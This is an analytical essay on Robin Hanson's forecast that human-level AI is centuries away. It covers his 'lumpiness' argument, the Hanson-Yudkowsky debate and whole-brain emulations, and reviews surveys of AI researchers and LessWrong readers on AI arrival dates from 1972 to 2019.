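Hanson used "lumpiness" to mean how far progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. His most concrete evidence on it was citation counts. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), he cited a paper in *Science* that divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, most fields follow the same curve, in which most articles have few citations and the most cited ones account for a fairly small share of the total. He told AI Impacts that mathematics has the same distribution, although people think of it as a subject of a few powerful results. He expected machine learning's citations to be unusually concentrated if the field advanced in unusually large jumps, and he said that such data could change his mind.

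Hanson also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. The biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. His explanation was that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works.

In 2008 he had illustrated this with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, in the exchange that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Engelbart planned for his team to build computer tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the key ideas decades early, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that the small insights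 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Citations may not measure the size of an advance, however. In a note added to the 2018 post, Hanson admitted that they might instead follow an article's rank within its field. The best article of the year would then collect the same share of citations whether it was slightly more important than the next one or a thousand times more important. All fields would show the same citation curve, however lumpy their progress was. Hanson thought this unlikely but offered no data against it.

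*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a LessWrong post, makes the related argument that the usual citation curves are compatible with sudden success, since mathematics and engineering have them too. In mathematics, the Poincaré conjecture stood unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on Richard Hamilton's ideas from the 1980s, so in hindsight the work was gradual, but nobody knew how many steps remained until the proof appeared. The Wright brothers' airplane was a similar surprise. A reader of Hanson's own post gave the first nuclear bomb as another example. None of the small improvements behind it caused an explosion alone, but together they produced a yield of 22 kilotons.

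In all three cases, gradual work produced a sudden result. Locomotives are different, because a slightly better locomotive is slightly more useful. Hanson's history makes it plausible that developing human-level AI will take many small steps. Whether people will see it coming depends on whether a machine with nine-tenths of the necessary parts can do nine-tenths of the work.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed human Go players without learning from any human games, was already a counterexample. Hanson compared it to a single large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. He acknowledged that two jumps like AlphaGo Zero in a row would be stronger evidence.

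### From small steps to a narrow range of dates

If AI requires only a single random jump with an average wait of 200 years, as in Hanson's example, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify preparing now. If AI needs many steps, the chance is almost zero, because all of the steps would have to happen within months.

Very few steps are enough to produce this effect. Suppose that AI needs k breakthroughs in sequence, and that each comes at random after an average of 200/k years. The average total wait is 200 years for every k, but its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 200/√k years. The chance that AI arrives within t years is

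P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where m = kt/200.

| Breakthroughs needed | Standard deviation | Chance next year | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% | 139 years |
| 2 | 141 years | 0.005% | 1.8% | 26% | 168 years |
| 5 | 89 years | Practically 0 | 0.02% | 11% | 187 years |
| 10 | 63 years | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 3% | 193 years |
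| 100 | 20 years | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 199 years |

Hanson's margin of 10% either way corresponds to about a hundred steps. According to the 2023 reviewer, Yudkowsky expected about ten insights to be enough, and sometimes thought that one or two important ones might be. An early surprise is a real possibility if one or two insights are enough, but not if it takes ten and the average wait is 200 years.

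But the number of steps does not determine the average wait, because small steps can follow one another quickly. If each of ten breakthroughs takes two years instead of twenty, the average wait is 20 years, and the chance of arrival within 20 years is 54%. The 2023 reviewer thought that recent AI had improved in the way Hanson described, and mentioned that OpenAI's Sam Altman had credited GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things. Hanson can be right about how AI improves and still be wrong about the date, since he based his average on researchers' reports of past progress, and any error in those reports carries over to his forecast.

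A narrow range of dates also requires knowing how much work remains. Hanson said that someone with no idea how much remains can only give a more or less random date. He believed that people with long experience in AI do have an idea, because they can list the simplifications that made a success like AlphaGo possible. He said that people in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, because they did not appreciate the range of other problems. He trusted long experience in the field more than researchers' direct forecasts, which gave much later dates when surveys asked about jobs instead of tasks.

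The LessWrong writer replied that nobody knows how many insights or lines of code are missing. Prominent experts name different steps, and none of them has built human-level AI. The writer thought nobody could justify saying that such AI will definitely not arrive within 20 years, but conceded that Hanson had not quite said that.

Even a little doubt about how much work remains has a large effect on the chance of AI arriving soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that two centuries of steady work remain and a 10% chance that only fifteen years do. She should then put the chance of AI within twenty years at about 10%, almost the same as if she expected one random jump. The history of innovation cannot rule out the fifteen-year case, so she would need evidence about AI itself to do that.

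### Intelligence as a collection of tools

A few insights could complete AI only if intelligence has a simple core, and Hanson doubted that it does. He said that in industry, schools and firms, most of the value of tools comes from a great many specialized ones and only a little from the most general, and he expected the same of minds. He suspected that people who disagree picture a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he was better in five basic ways rather than a hundred thousand small ones.

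Hanson explained why the small parts are easy to overlook by comparing the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its running time on 100 of them. All parts of a brain run at once, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist who understood nearly all of the tissue could therefore still understand very little of the program. For a similar reason, he did not think that enough computing power would produce intelligence by itself. Computers had passed the cockroach's computing power long ago, but no machine could do everything a cockroach does.

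Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since humans became far more capable than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain. Hanson read the research as showing that humans had become modestly better at watching, copying and communicating, until they could pass on what they learned and knowledge accumulated through culture. This account doesn't require a major redesign of the brain, but it does imply that a modest improvement can have an enormous effect once it crosses a threshold. People who fear that human-level AI could arrive surprisingly early have something similar in mind.

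A stronger objection comes from machine learning. People might need centuries to write 100,000 small tools by hand, but a general learning method could acquire many of them in one training run. Hanson acknowledged in the interview that people who think in terms of machine learning hope for this, but he thought existing methods were not close to achieving it. In 2008 he had thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge into a database by hand.

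In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson quoted the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah, who drew the opposite lesson from recent progress. Shah had observed that in several fields a single system trained on a whole task works better than one assembled from designed parts. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of structure, and that systems of much larger scope would need more.

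Later language models partly support each side. The 2023 reviewer counted the training of models like GPT-4 on a large share of all human writing somewhat in Hanson's favor, since Hanson had stressed how much accumulated knowledge matters. But the reviewer also noted that one design, the transformer, now serves language, images and speech. Hanson may well have been right that intelligence needs a vast number of small pieces. The date of human-level AI depends more on whether people have to build those pieces one at a time, and language models acquire a great many of them from text.

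This part of Hanson's case depends more on facts about minds and machines than on a choice of comparison, and he proposed a way to test it. Teams could build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, then measure how much the architecture matters. He would keep his view if architecture made a difference of 10%, but a factor of 100 would mean that one group could suddenly pull far ahead.

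### Whether to build a field early

Hanson argued that it was too soon to build up a field of AI safety because people who work on a problem later know more about it and have more resources. Anyone who wants to start early therefore has to show that waiting would be too late. The prospect of a sudden takeover by one system would be a reason to start early, but in 2008 he gave a hand-coded system less than a 1% chance of going without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%. Barring such a takeover, he expected AI to go wrong on a small scale first, as cars do, and he noted that engineers analyze possible failures most usefully when they have a concrete design.

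Hanson thought some people should consider possible problems with AI, though ten to a hundred would probably be enough. He also thought it might be time to set up a system for tracking how close AI was. He worried that years of alarm would make the public ignore a later, better-founded warning, and gave the example of space colonization enthusiasts, who he said had been announcing for fifty years that its time had come.

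Bergal thought long timelines explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk. The LessWrong writer agreed that there would be far more to do later but thought there was already plenty to do. Today's research helps determine which kind of AI people will eventually build, and countries could more easily agree to abandon a dangerous approach while it is decades from working than after someone has published the code. Gradual progress would not remove the danger either, because if human-level AI takes N years and learning to make it safe takes N + 5, safety comes too late even when everyone sees AI coming.

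These are good reasons to start early if AI is decades away, but much weaker ones if it is centuries away, because later generations would have time to do the same work with better knowledge. The practical disagreement therefore depends on when AI will arrive.

### Emulations as the exception

Hanson expected whole-brain emulations sooner, so his forecast of centuries did not cover them. He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulation would require cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. None was good enough yet, but he thought all three probably would be within roughly a century. *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* quotes the website for *The Age of Em*, which puts the arrival of cheap emulations "within perhaps a century". In 2008 he had guessed two to six decades, and he and Yudkowsky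 had agreed that some form of machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century.

Hanson did not consider the exact date central to the book. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he wrote that emulations would come before ordinary human-level AI even if they took many centuries.

Emulations would also shorten the wait for ordinary AI. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of progress at past rates correspond to twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. Hanson thought an economy of emulations might double every month, so the remaining progress might take ten months. It might take twenty if half the growth came from making more emulations rather than new ideas. To the emulations, who would think much faster than people, those months would feel like ten centuries or more.

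In calendar time, ordinary AI would then arrive after about 150 years instead of 300. If emulations came after one century, about thirteen doublings would remain, and ordinary AI would follow in little more than a year. Hanson's "centuries" were therefore centuries of progress at the current pace, and he did not expect the world to go several centuries without machines that could do people's work.

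Hanson's prediction that emulations would come first has done badly. The 2023 reviewer judged that AI was well on its way while emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008, and credited Yudkowsky with the better forecast. Even after GPT-3 appeared, Hanson guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

### Which history to compare with

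Economic history was another reason Hanson expected a great change within about a century. In 2008 he described long periods of steady growth that ended when much faster growth began. He counted four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a talk titled *The Age of Em*, he projected the pattern forward to another transition sometime in the next century or so, after which the economy would double roughly every month.

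Past progress in AI subfields pointed to two to four centuries, while past economic growth pointed to about one. Hanson could accept both estimates because emulation could transform the economy before AI researchers succeeded. Someone who trusts the growth record but doubts emulation needs another cause for the next transition, and ordinary AI is an obvious candidate.

Yudkowsky called this kind of problem "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One LessWrong commenter had compared the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Hanson compared it with past changes in economic growth and got a very different answer.

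In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide when a new case has similar causes, as in estimating how long an ordinary project will take, but he thought past cases fail as a guide to something truly new. Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, had depended on human engineers. If minds running a million times faster took over their work, he saw no reason for the old rate to continue.

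This reasoning did not give Yudkowsky a date of his own. He had once estimated AI's arrival from hardware trends, but stopped when he realized that the hardware needed depends on how well the designers understand intelligence. He could argue that progress would speed up under certain conditions, but not by how much or when. A commenter objected that nobody can refute a prediction without a date, and Yudkowsky asked whether he should pretend to know one. Another commenter pointed out that he still had to act, and that someone who expects AI next year should act very differently from someone who expects it in 2100. In a later paper he wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either."

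In the 2008 debate, therefore, Yudkowsky mainly rejected the idea that past trends could supply a date, rather than defending a short timeline against Hanson's long one. Hanson conceded part of this. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern of growth transitions failed to continue, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half. A forecaster who saw a similar chance that AI research would depart from its past pace, and assigned even a fifth of that chance to a large speed-up, would put 5–10% on human-level AI arriving far earlier than Hanson forecast.

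## Surveys of AI researchers before 2020

Yudkowsky would not name a decade for human-level AI, but hundreds of AI researchers did in surveys. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated) has 18 entries up to 2019. The median dates for a 50% chance of something like human-level AI mostly fell between 2035 and 2074, so the typical respondent expected it much sooner than Hanson did. How unusual Hanson was depends on the share of respondents whose 50% date was more than 100 years away, and for most surveys we can only work out limits on that share.

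### From 1972 to 2011

In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would have intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint his results as percentages: 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 40% of the 62 expected it to take more than 50 years, and an unknown share of those expected more than 100. The median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts points out that this conflicts with the common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic.

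Long timelines were more common at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the field's founding meeting there. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 chose a date within 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". At least 41% of the voters therefore expected no such machine for at least a century, and the share could be as high as 81%, depending on how many of those who chose "more than 50 years" meant a century or more.

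Hanson assumed that the machines would come, so a vote for "never" does not match his view. Some voters may have taken "every other aspect" to include feelings or consciousness. On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting, but also graduate students and a few theoreticians.

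FHI polled the participants of its Winter Intelligence conference in 2011, and 35 people (41%) answered. Their median dates for human-level machine intelligence were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Even at a meeting of people who took advanced AI seriously, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 139 years.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom asked about the easier version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which machines match a typical person in most professions. Respondents could choose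 any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median 50% date | Mean 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2092 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2073 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2097 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2072 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 2081 | 2075 |

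The means are later than the medians because an answer can be centuries later than the median but not centuries earlier. A few very late answers can produce this gap, so it doesn't show that a sizeable minority had long timelines. Among the most cited researchers, the mean was 22 years later than the median and the standard deviation was 110 years. One answer of about 2640 would produce almost the same figures if everyone else had answered about 2050. Five answers of 2178 would produce the same mean but less than half the standard deviation.

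The number of people who ticked "never" is a firmer figure, at seven (4%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. On an earlier question about promising research approaches, however, 17.8% had chosen "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Some of them must then have given a year by which machines would probably do most people's jobs, so answers were not always consistent.

### Etzioni's four answers

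In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honored for their long records in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, his only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

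Respondents who expected superintelligence in 30 years had to choose the same answer as those who expected it in 300, so the result may support Hanson less than it appears to. The published percentages don't show how long a wait each of the 54 people who chose that answer expected. The share of all respondents who expected a wait of more than a century could be anywhere from 25% to 92.5%.

We know of two people who probably chose that answer for different reasons. One was Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who was worried about the risks, and the other was an anonymous fellow, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, who expected superintelligence to take "centuries most likely".

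Etzioni presented the survey as evidence against Bostrom's concerns and treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that his numbers agreed with Bostrom's. The earlier survey supports them. Its most cited researchers gave a median estimate of 2050 for machines that could do most jobs, and an even chance that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey without expecting to wait a century.

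### Larger surveys from 2016 to 2019

The 2016 survey by Grace and her coauthors got 352 responses, a response rate of 21%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the simple medians behind the combined forecast. Among people who named years for the harder version of HLMI, the medians were 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. At least half of them therefore saw at least a 10% chance that it would take a century or longer.

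The published results do not include the share of respondents whose 50% date was a century or more away, but a 2023 repeat of the survey allows a rough estimate. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reports that the median answer to the same question in 2023 was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years, or two and a half times the median. If the 2016 answers varied in the same proportion around their median of 40 years, the 85th percentile was 100 years, and about 15% of respondents had a 50% date at least that far away.

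Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that AGI enthusiasts had made the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey too early. He used their definition of HLMI to survey 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 for the AI group and 2065 for the robotics group, while 548 readers of a news article gave 2039, close to Müller and Bostrom's overall figure. For a 90% chance, the experts' medians were 2109 and 2118. The last choices on Walsh's form were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so most experts must have chosen one of the last two, which means they saw at least a 10% chance that HLMI would not arrive this century.

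Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, recruited people at random at three conferences in 2018. They asked, among other things, when a single system would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, and the mean was 106 years. Fifteen of the 164 people who finished the survey (9%) gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and his coauthors counted as "never".

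The last large survey of the period, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), ran mostly in late 2019. It got usable forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their old answers. Over three years of rapid progress, this group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change that size in so small a group could be chance.

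| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Event | 50% date | Evidence on waits of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 62 of 67 people, probably | Unknown | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | At most 40% of respondents expected one |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Unknown | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | 41–81% expected one or said "never" |
| FHI conference, 2011 | 35 | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | Typical respondent left a 10% chance after 2150 |
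| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most human professions | 2040 | 4% said "never" for the 50% date |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | Superintelligence | After 2041 | 25–92.5% expected one or said "never" |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | Perhaps 15% had a median that late |
| Walsh, 2017 | 301 experts | Unstated | Most human professions | 2061–2065 | Fewer than half had a median after 2100 |
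| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 | 40% | 99% of paid tasks, one system | 2068 | 9% gave an answer that counted as "never" |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | Combined forecast left a 10% chance after 2119 |

People who expected AI to take centuries were therefore a minority in most of these surveys, but probably not a tiny one. They may not have known they were unusual. Grace (2017) reported in *Some survey results!* that forecasts varied a lot, yet more than half of the people she asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

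### Why jobs took longer than tasks

A 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues produced one combined forecast close to Hanson's. It gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, within 122 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, the 50% date was 45 years away. The survey assigned respondents to the two questions at random, so the 77-year difference must come from the questions and not from the people.

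The simple medians show where the dates moved:

| Event | Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labor | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| One of the last occupations | 50 / 100 / 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| AI researcher's job | 25 / 50 / 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
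| Surgeon's job | 10 / 30 / 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |

AI Impacts argues that the order is backwards. If machines can do every task, they can do every part of every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents placed the automation of even a single job, AI researcher, later than HLMI, although AI research consists of tasks. A job also requires deciding what needs doing and combining the results, but that can hardly explain a gap of several decades in which machines do every task better than people.

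A difference in the instructions might explain part of the gap. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. But the median chance within 20 years was 10% for the HLMI question and 0.01% for the occupations question. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to consider it about 99.9% likely to stop AI that would otherwise have arrived by then.

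Respondents may also have resisted the idea of machines replacing all workers, or had adoption in mind despite the question's wording. Even so, they predicted that machines could replace truck drivers in ten years and retail salespeople in less than fifteen.

The order of the questions looks more important. Before the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for four specific jobs. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. The typical date for this last occupation was 100 years away, so anyone who gave that answer had to put full automation at least that late to be consistent. People who answered the HLMI question did not first have to think of the hardest case.

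In Walsh's survey, experts judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before they gave a date for HLMI. Their median estimate was still only about 44 years away, so thinking about jobs does not by itself produce very long timelines. But Walsh asked when machines could do *most* professions, and the experts did not have to name the last profession to be automated.

Gruetzemacher and his coauthors found that forecasts depended heavily on the last few percent of tasks. For collections of specialized systems, the median forecast was 25 years until they could do 90% of paid tasks and 50 years until they could do 99%. Given that doubling, people who seriously consider 100% could easily forecast a century. On this explanation, the people who gave 45 years were picturing most tasks, or typical ones, rather than literally every task.

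It is harder to say which group forecast better. Naming the last occupation may have made people notice a real obstacle, or the series of questions may have pushed each date later than the one before, whatever the respondents believed. A survey could test this by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task first. If their dates also moved past a century, the cause would be thinking about a hard case rather than the word "occupation".

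The figure of 122 years is also less reliable than it looks. People who named years typically gave 90 years for a 50% chance. The others gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead, so their later forecasts came from fitted curves. But the long forecasts did not come only from curve fitting. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that 15% of the people who named a year gave 200 years or more for full automation. He also found that the fitted forecasts for 2080 and 2100 split into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. An average date in the next century can therefore obscure a split between people who expect full automation within a lifetime and people who hardly expect it at all.

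### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the answer also affected forecasts in 2016. People who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, but those who gave its chance within 40 years had a median of 30%, when consistent answers would have given 50%. The gap was wider for automating the AI researcher's job, where people who named a year put an even chance at 50 years and those who gave a probability put the chance within 50 years at 10%. Zhang and her coauthors found the effect again in 2019, when people who named years gave waits 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities.

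One likely reason is that people asked for the year by which AI has a 90% chance of arriving must imagine it arriving, while those asked for the chance that it arrives in the next 20 years can write zero. Grace and her coauthors found no clear guidance in forecasting research about which form of the question is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

The older surveys by FHI, Müller and Bostrom, and Walsh all asked for years. If asking for probabilities comes closer to what researchers believe, those surveys made very long timelines look rarer than they were. The correction for HLMI would still be modest. If the chance of HLMI is 30% over 40 years and the yearly chance never falls, the cumulative chance reaches 50% within 78 years. That is nearly twice the median from asking for years, but still less than a century.

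The typical respondent gave full automation a 3% chance of happening within 50 years. For the chance to reach 50% within 100 years, the chance in the second half-century would have to be about 48%, sixteen times as high as in the first. Many people who answered in this form probably had very long timelines for the automation of all jobs, even if they would not have described their views that way.

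### Hanson's use of the gap

According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of his 2019 interview, Hanson thinks we shouldn't believe the surveys' main result, that human-level AI is 50 years away, because researchers give different answers when someone rephrases the question.

Hanson is right that a forecast that moves by 77 years with a change of wording does not come from a settled view about AI. But the argument applies equally to the 122-year forecast. If the wording produced both numbers, neither is good evidence, and he cannot reject the shorter one and count the longer one in his favor. The gap weakens the surveys as evidence against him, but his own forecast still depends on his other arguments.

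Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, compared Hanson's estimate with researchers' estimate of 50 years, which was their answer to a question about tasks. Next to their 2016 answer about occupations, Hanson's "at least a century" is an ordinary forecast rather than an eccentric one.

### Predictions that people chose to publish

Published predictions differ from survey results. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. Only seven were later than 2100, including three of the 62 expert predictions (about 5%).

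This percentage probably understates how common long timelines were. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2090 had a timeline of more than a century but does not count as "beyond 2100". Philosophers and scientists who argued that AI was impossible gave no date, so they are not among the 95. By contrast, everyone at AI@50 could vote, and four in five said more than 50 years or never.

Armstrong and Sotala also had reason to doubt the experts who gave early dates. About a third of expert predictions, and a slightly larger share of non-expert predictions, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Experts get almost no feedback on such forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no more skill than anyone else. This supports Hanson's distrust of direct forecasts, but it also counts against expert forecasts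 that AI is centuries away.

### Who answered and who did not

Critics of Müller and Bostrom's survey attributed its early dates to who was surveyed. Of the 170 respondents, 72 were participants in AGI conferences, which they had attended because they wanted to build general intelligence or cared about its effects. This group was also the most willing to answer. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, welcomed the 2016 survey partly because it did not oversample "weird futurist conferences".

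Leaving out the futurists adds only one or two decades to the forecast, far too little to produce a timeline of centuries like Hanson's. The AGI group's median was 2040, and the other three groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. Walsh's mainstream researchers, asked about the same event four years later, gave dates in the early 2060s.

Where respondents had studied made a bigger difference. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with North American degrees expected it in 74. No region's estimate for HLMI was over a century, but the estimates for full automation all were, at 104 years for Asia, 131 for Europe and 169 for North America.

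The views of people who declined to answer are harder to assess. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If many people refused for that reason, the surveys missed the people most likely to have very long timelines. Müller and Bostrom therefore pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, but only three did. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third expected it later. Three replies are too few to show whether non-respondents generally had longer timelines.

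The 2016 survey was less exposed to selection bias because its invitation did not mention the subject. Nonrespondents had more citations and had worked longer in the field, but neither trait predicted later dates among respondents. Still, 79% of the researchers contacted did not reply. If 15% of respondents had very long timelines for HLMI, and nonrespondents were twice as likely to have them, the share among everyone contacted would be about 27%.

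## Polls of LessWrong readers and AI-safety researchers

Most of the AI researchers in these surveys had probably never read Hanson, but many LessWrong readers had. In the site's 2011 survey, 302 of the 1,090 respondents had been readers since Hanson and Yudkowsky shared Overcoming Bias. Five of the site's surveys between 2009 and 2016 reported when a typical reader expected the Singularity. These results are the best evidence of how common late dates were among people who could follow both men's arguments.

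### The year of the Singularity

The Singularity is a supposed future time when technological change becomes so fast that nobody can predict what comes after it. Most writers expect machines smarter than people to cause it. Some use the word only for an "intelligence explosion", in which such machines design better machines, while others include very rapid growth from any cause. The surveys did not define the word, and in 2016 respondents asked for a definition in the next survey. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 could therefore put the Singularity in the same year or decades later. Hanson's economy of emulations might also count as a Singularity before anyone had programmed a human-level AI.

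| Survey | People who took it | People who gave a year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Years to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Under 200 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 2067 | Unpublished | 58 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Unpublished | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,195 | 2060 | 2089 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,177 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 1,233 | Unpublished | 2080 | Unpublished | 64 |

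Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, also asked the question in 2012 but did not report the answers. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) gives the sum and mean of that year's answers, and dividing the sum by the mean shows that 1,233 people answered. The means are useless because some answers were absurd. In 2009 someone answered 100,000 AD, and in 2013 several people filled the whole answer field with nines. Removing the absurd answers in 2013 moved the median by only one year.

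In 2011, 2013 and 2014, at least a quarter of the people who gave a year chose 2150 or later, then 136 to 139 years away. The median answer was less than a century away each time, so between a quarter and a half of them expected to wait more than a hundred years. Among AI researchers asked about HLMI in 2016, the comparable share was perhaps 15%.

Alexander worried that asking earlier in the survey whether humanity would survive until 2100 had biased answers toward that year, so he changed the order of the questions after 104 responses in 2011. He found no significant difference. The 2011 results also didn't fit the common suspicion that futurists place the Singularity just inside their own lifetimes. A commenter calculated that the median respondent, who was 25, could expect to live until about 2063, but the median date given for the Singularity was 2080.

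### Whether "never" counts

The 2009 and 2011 surveys did not make clear whether respondents should assume that a Singularity would eventually happen. Suppose that in 2011 a reader gave it a 60% chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the next 120 years, or half a percentage point a year. If she assumed that it would happen, she would answer 2071, when the chance reached 30%, half of the total. If she allowed for it never happening, she would answer 2111, 40 years later, when the chance reached 50%. If she gave the Singularity less than a 50% chance of ever happening, no year would fit the second reading.

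Respondents read the question both ways. One assumed that a Singularity would occur. Another wrote that he had kept adding years until the total probability reached 50%, and that this gave a much later year than if he had made that assumption.

The organizers later told respondents to assume that the Singularity would occur. This should have led to earlier dates, but the upper quartile was still 2150 in 2013 and 2014, and the medians were about ten years later than in 2011. The ambiguity therefore does not explain why so many readers gave late dates.

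The clearer wording, however, leaves out people's doubts that a Singularity will ever come. A median date in the usual sense includes those doubts, so it would be later than the year respondents wrote down. *LessWrong 2016 Survey* (2016) told respondents to leave the question blank if they thought a Singularity too unlikely to be worth assuming, so people with the strongest doubts gave no year. About a quarter of those who answered the neighboring question on cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, left the Singularity question blank. Some may have had other reasons, as one respondent skipped it because the term was not "well-defined enough".

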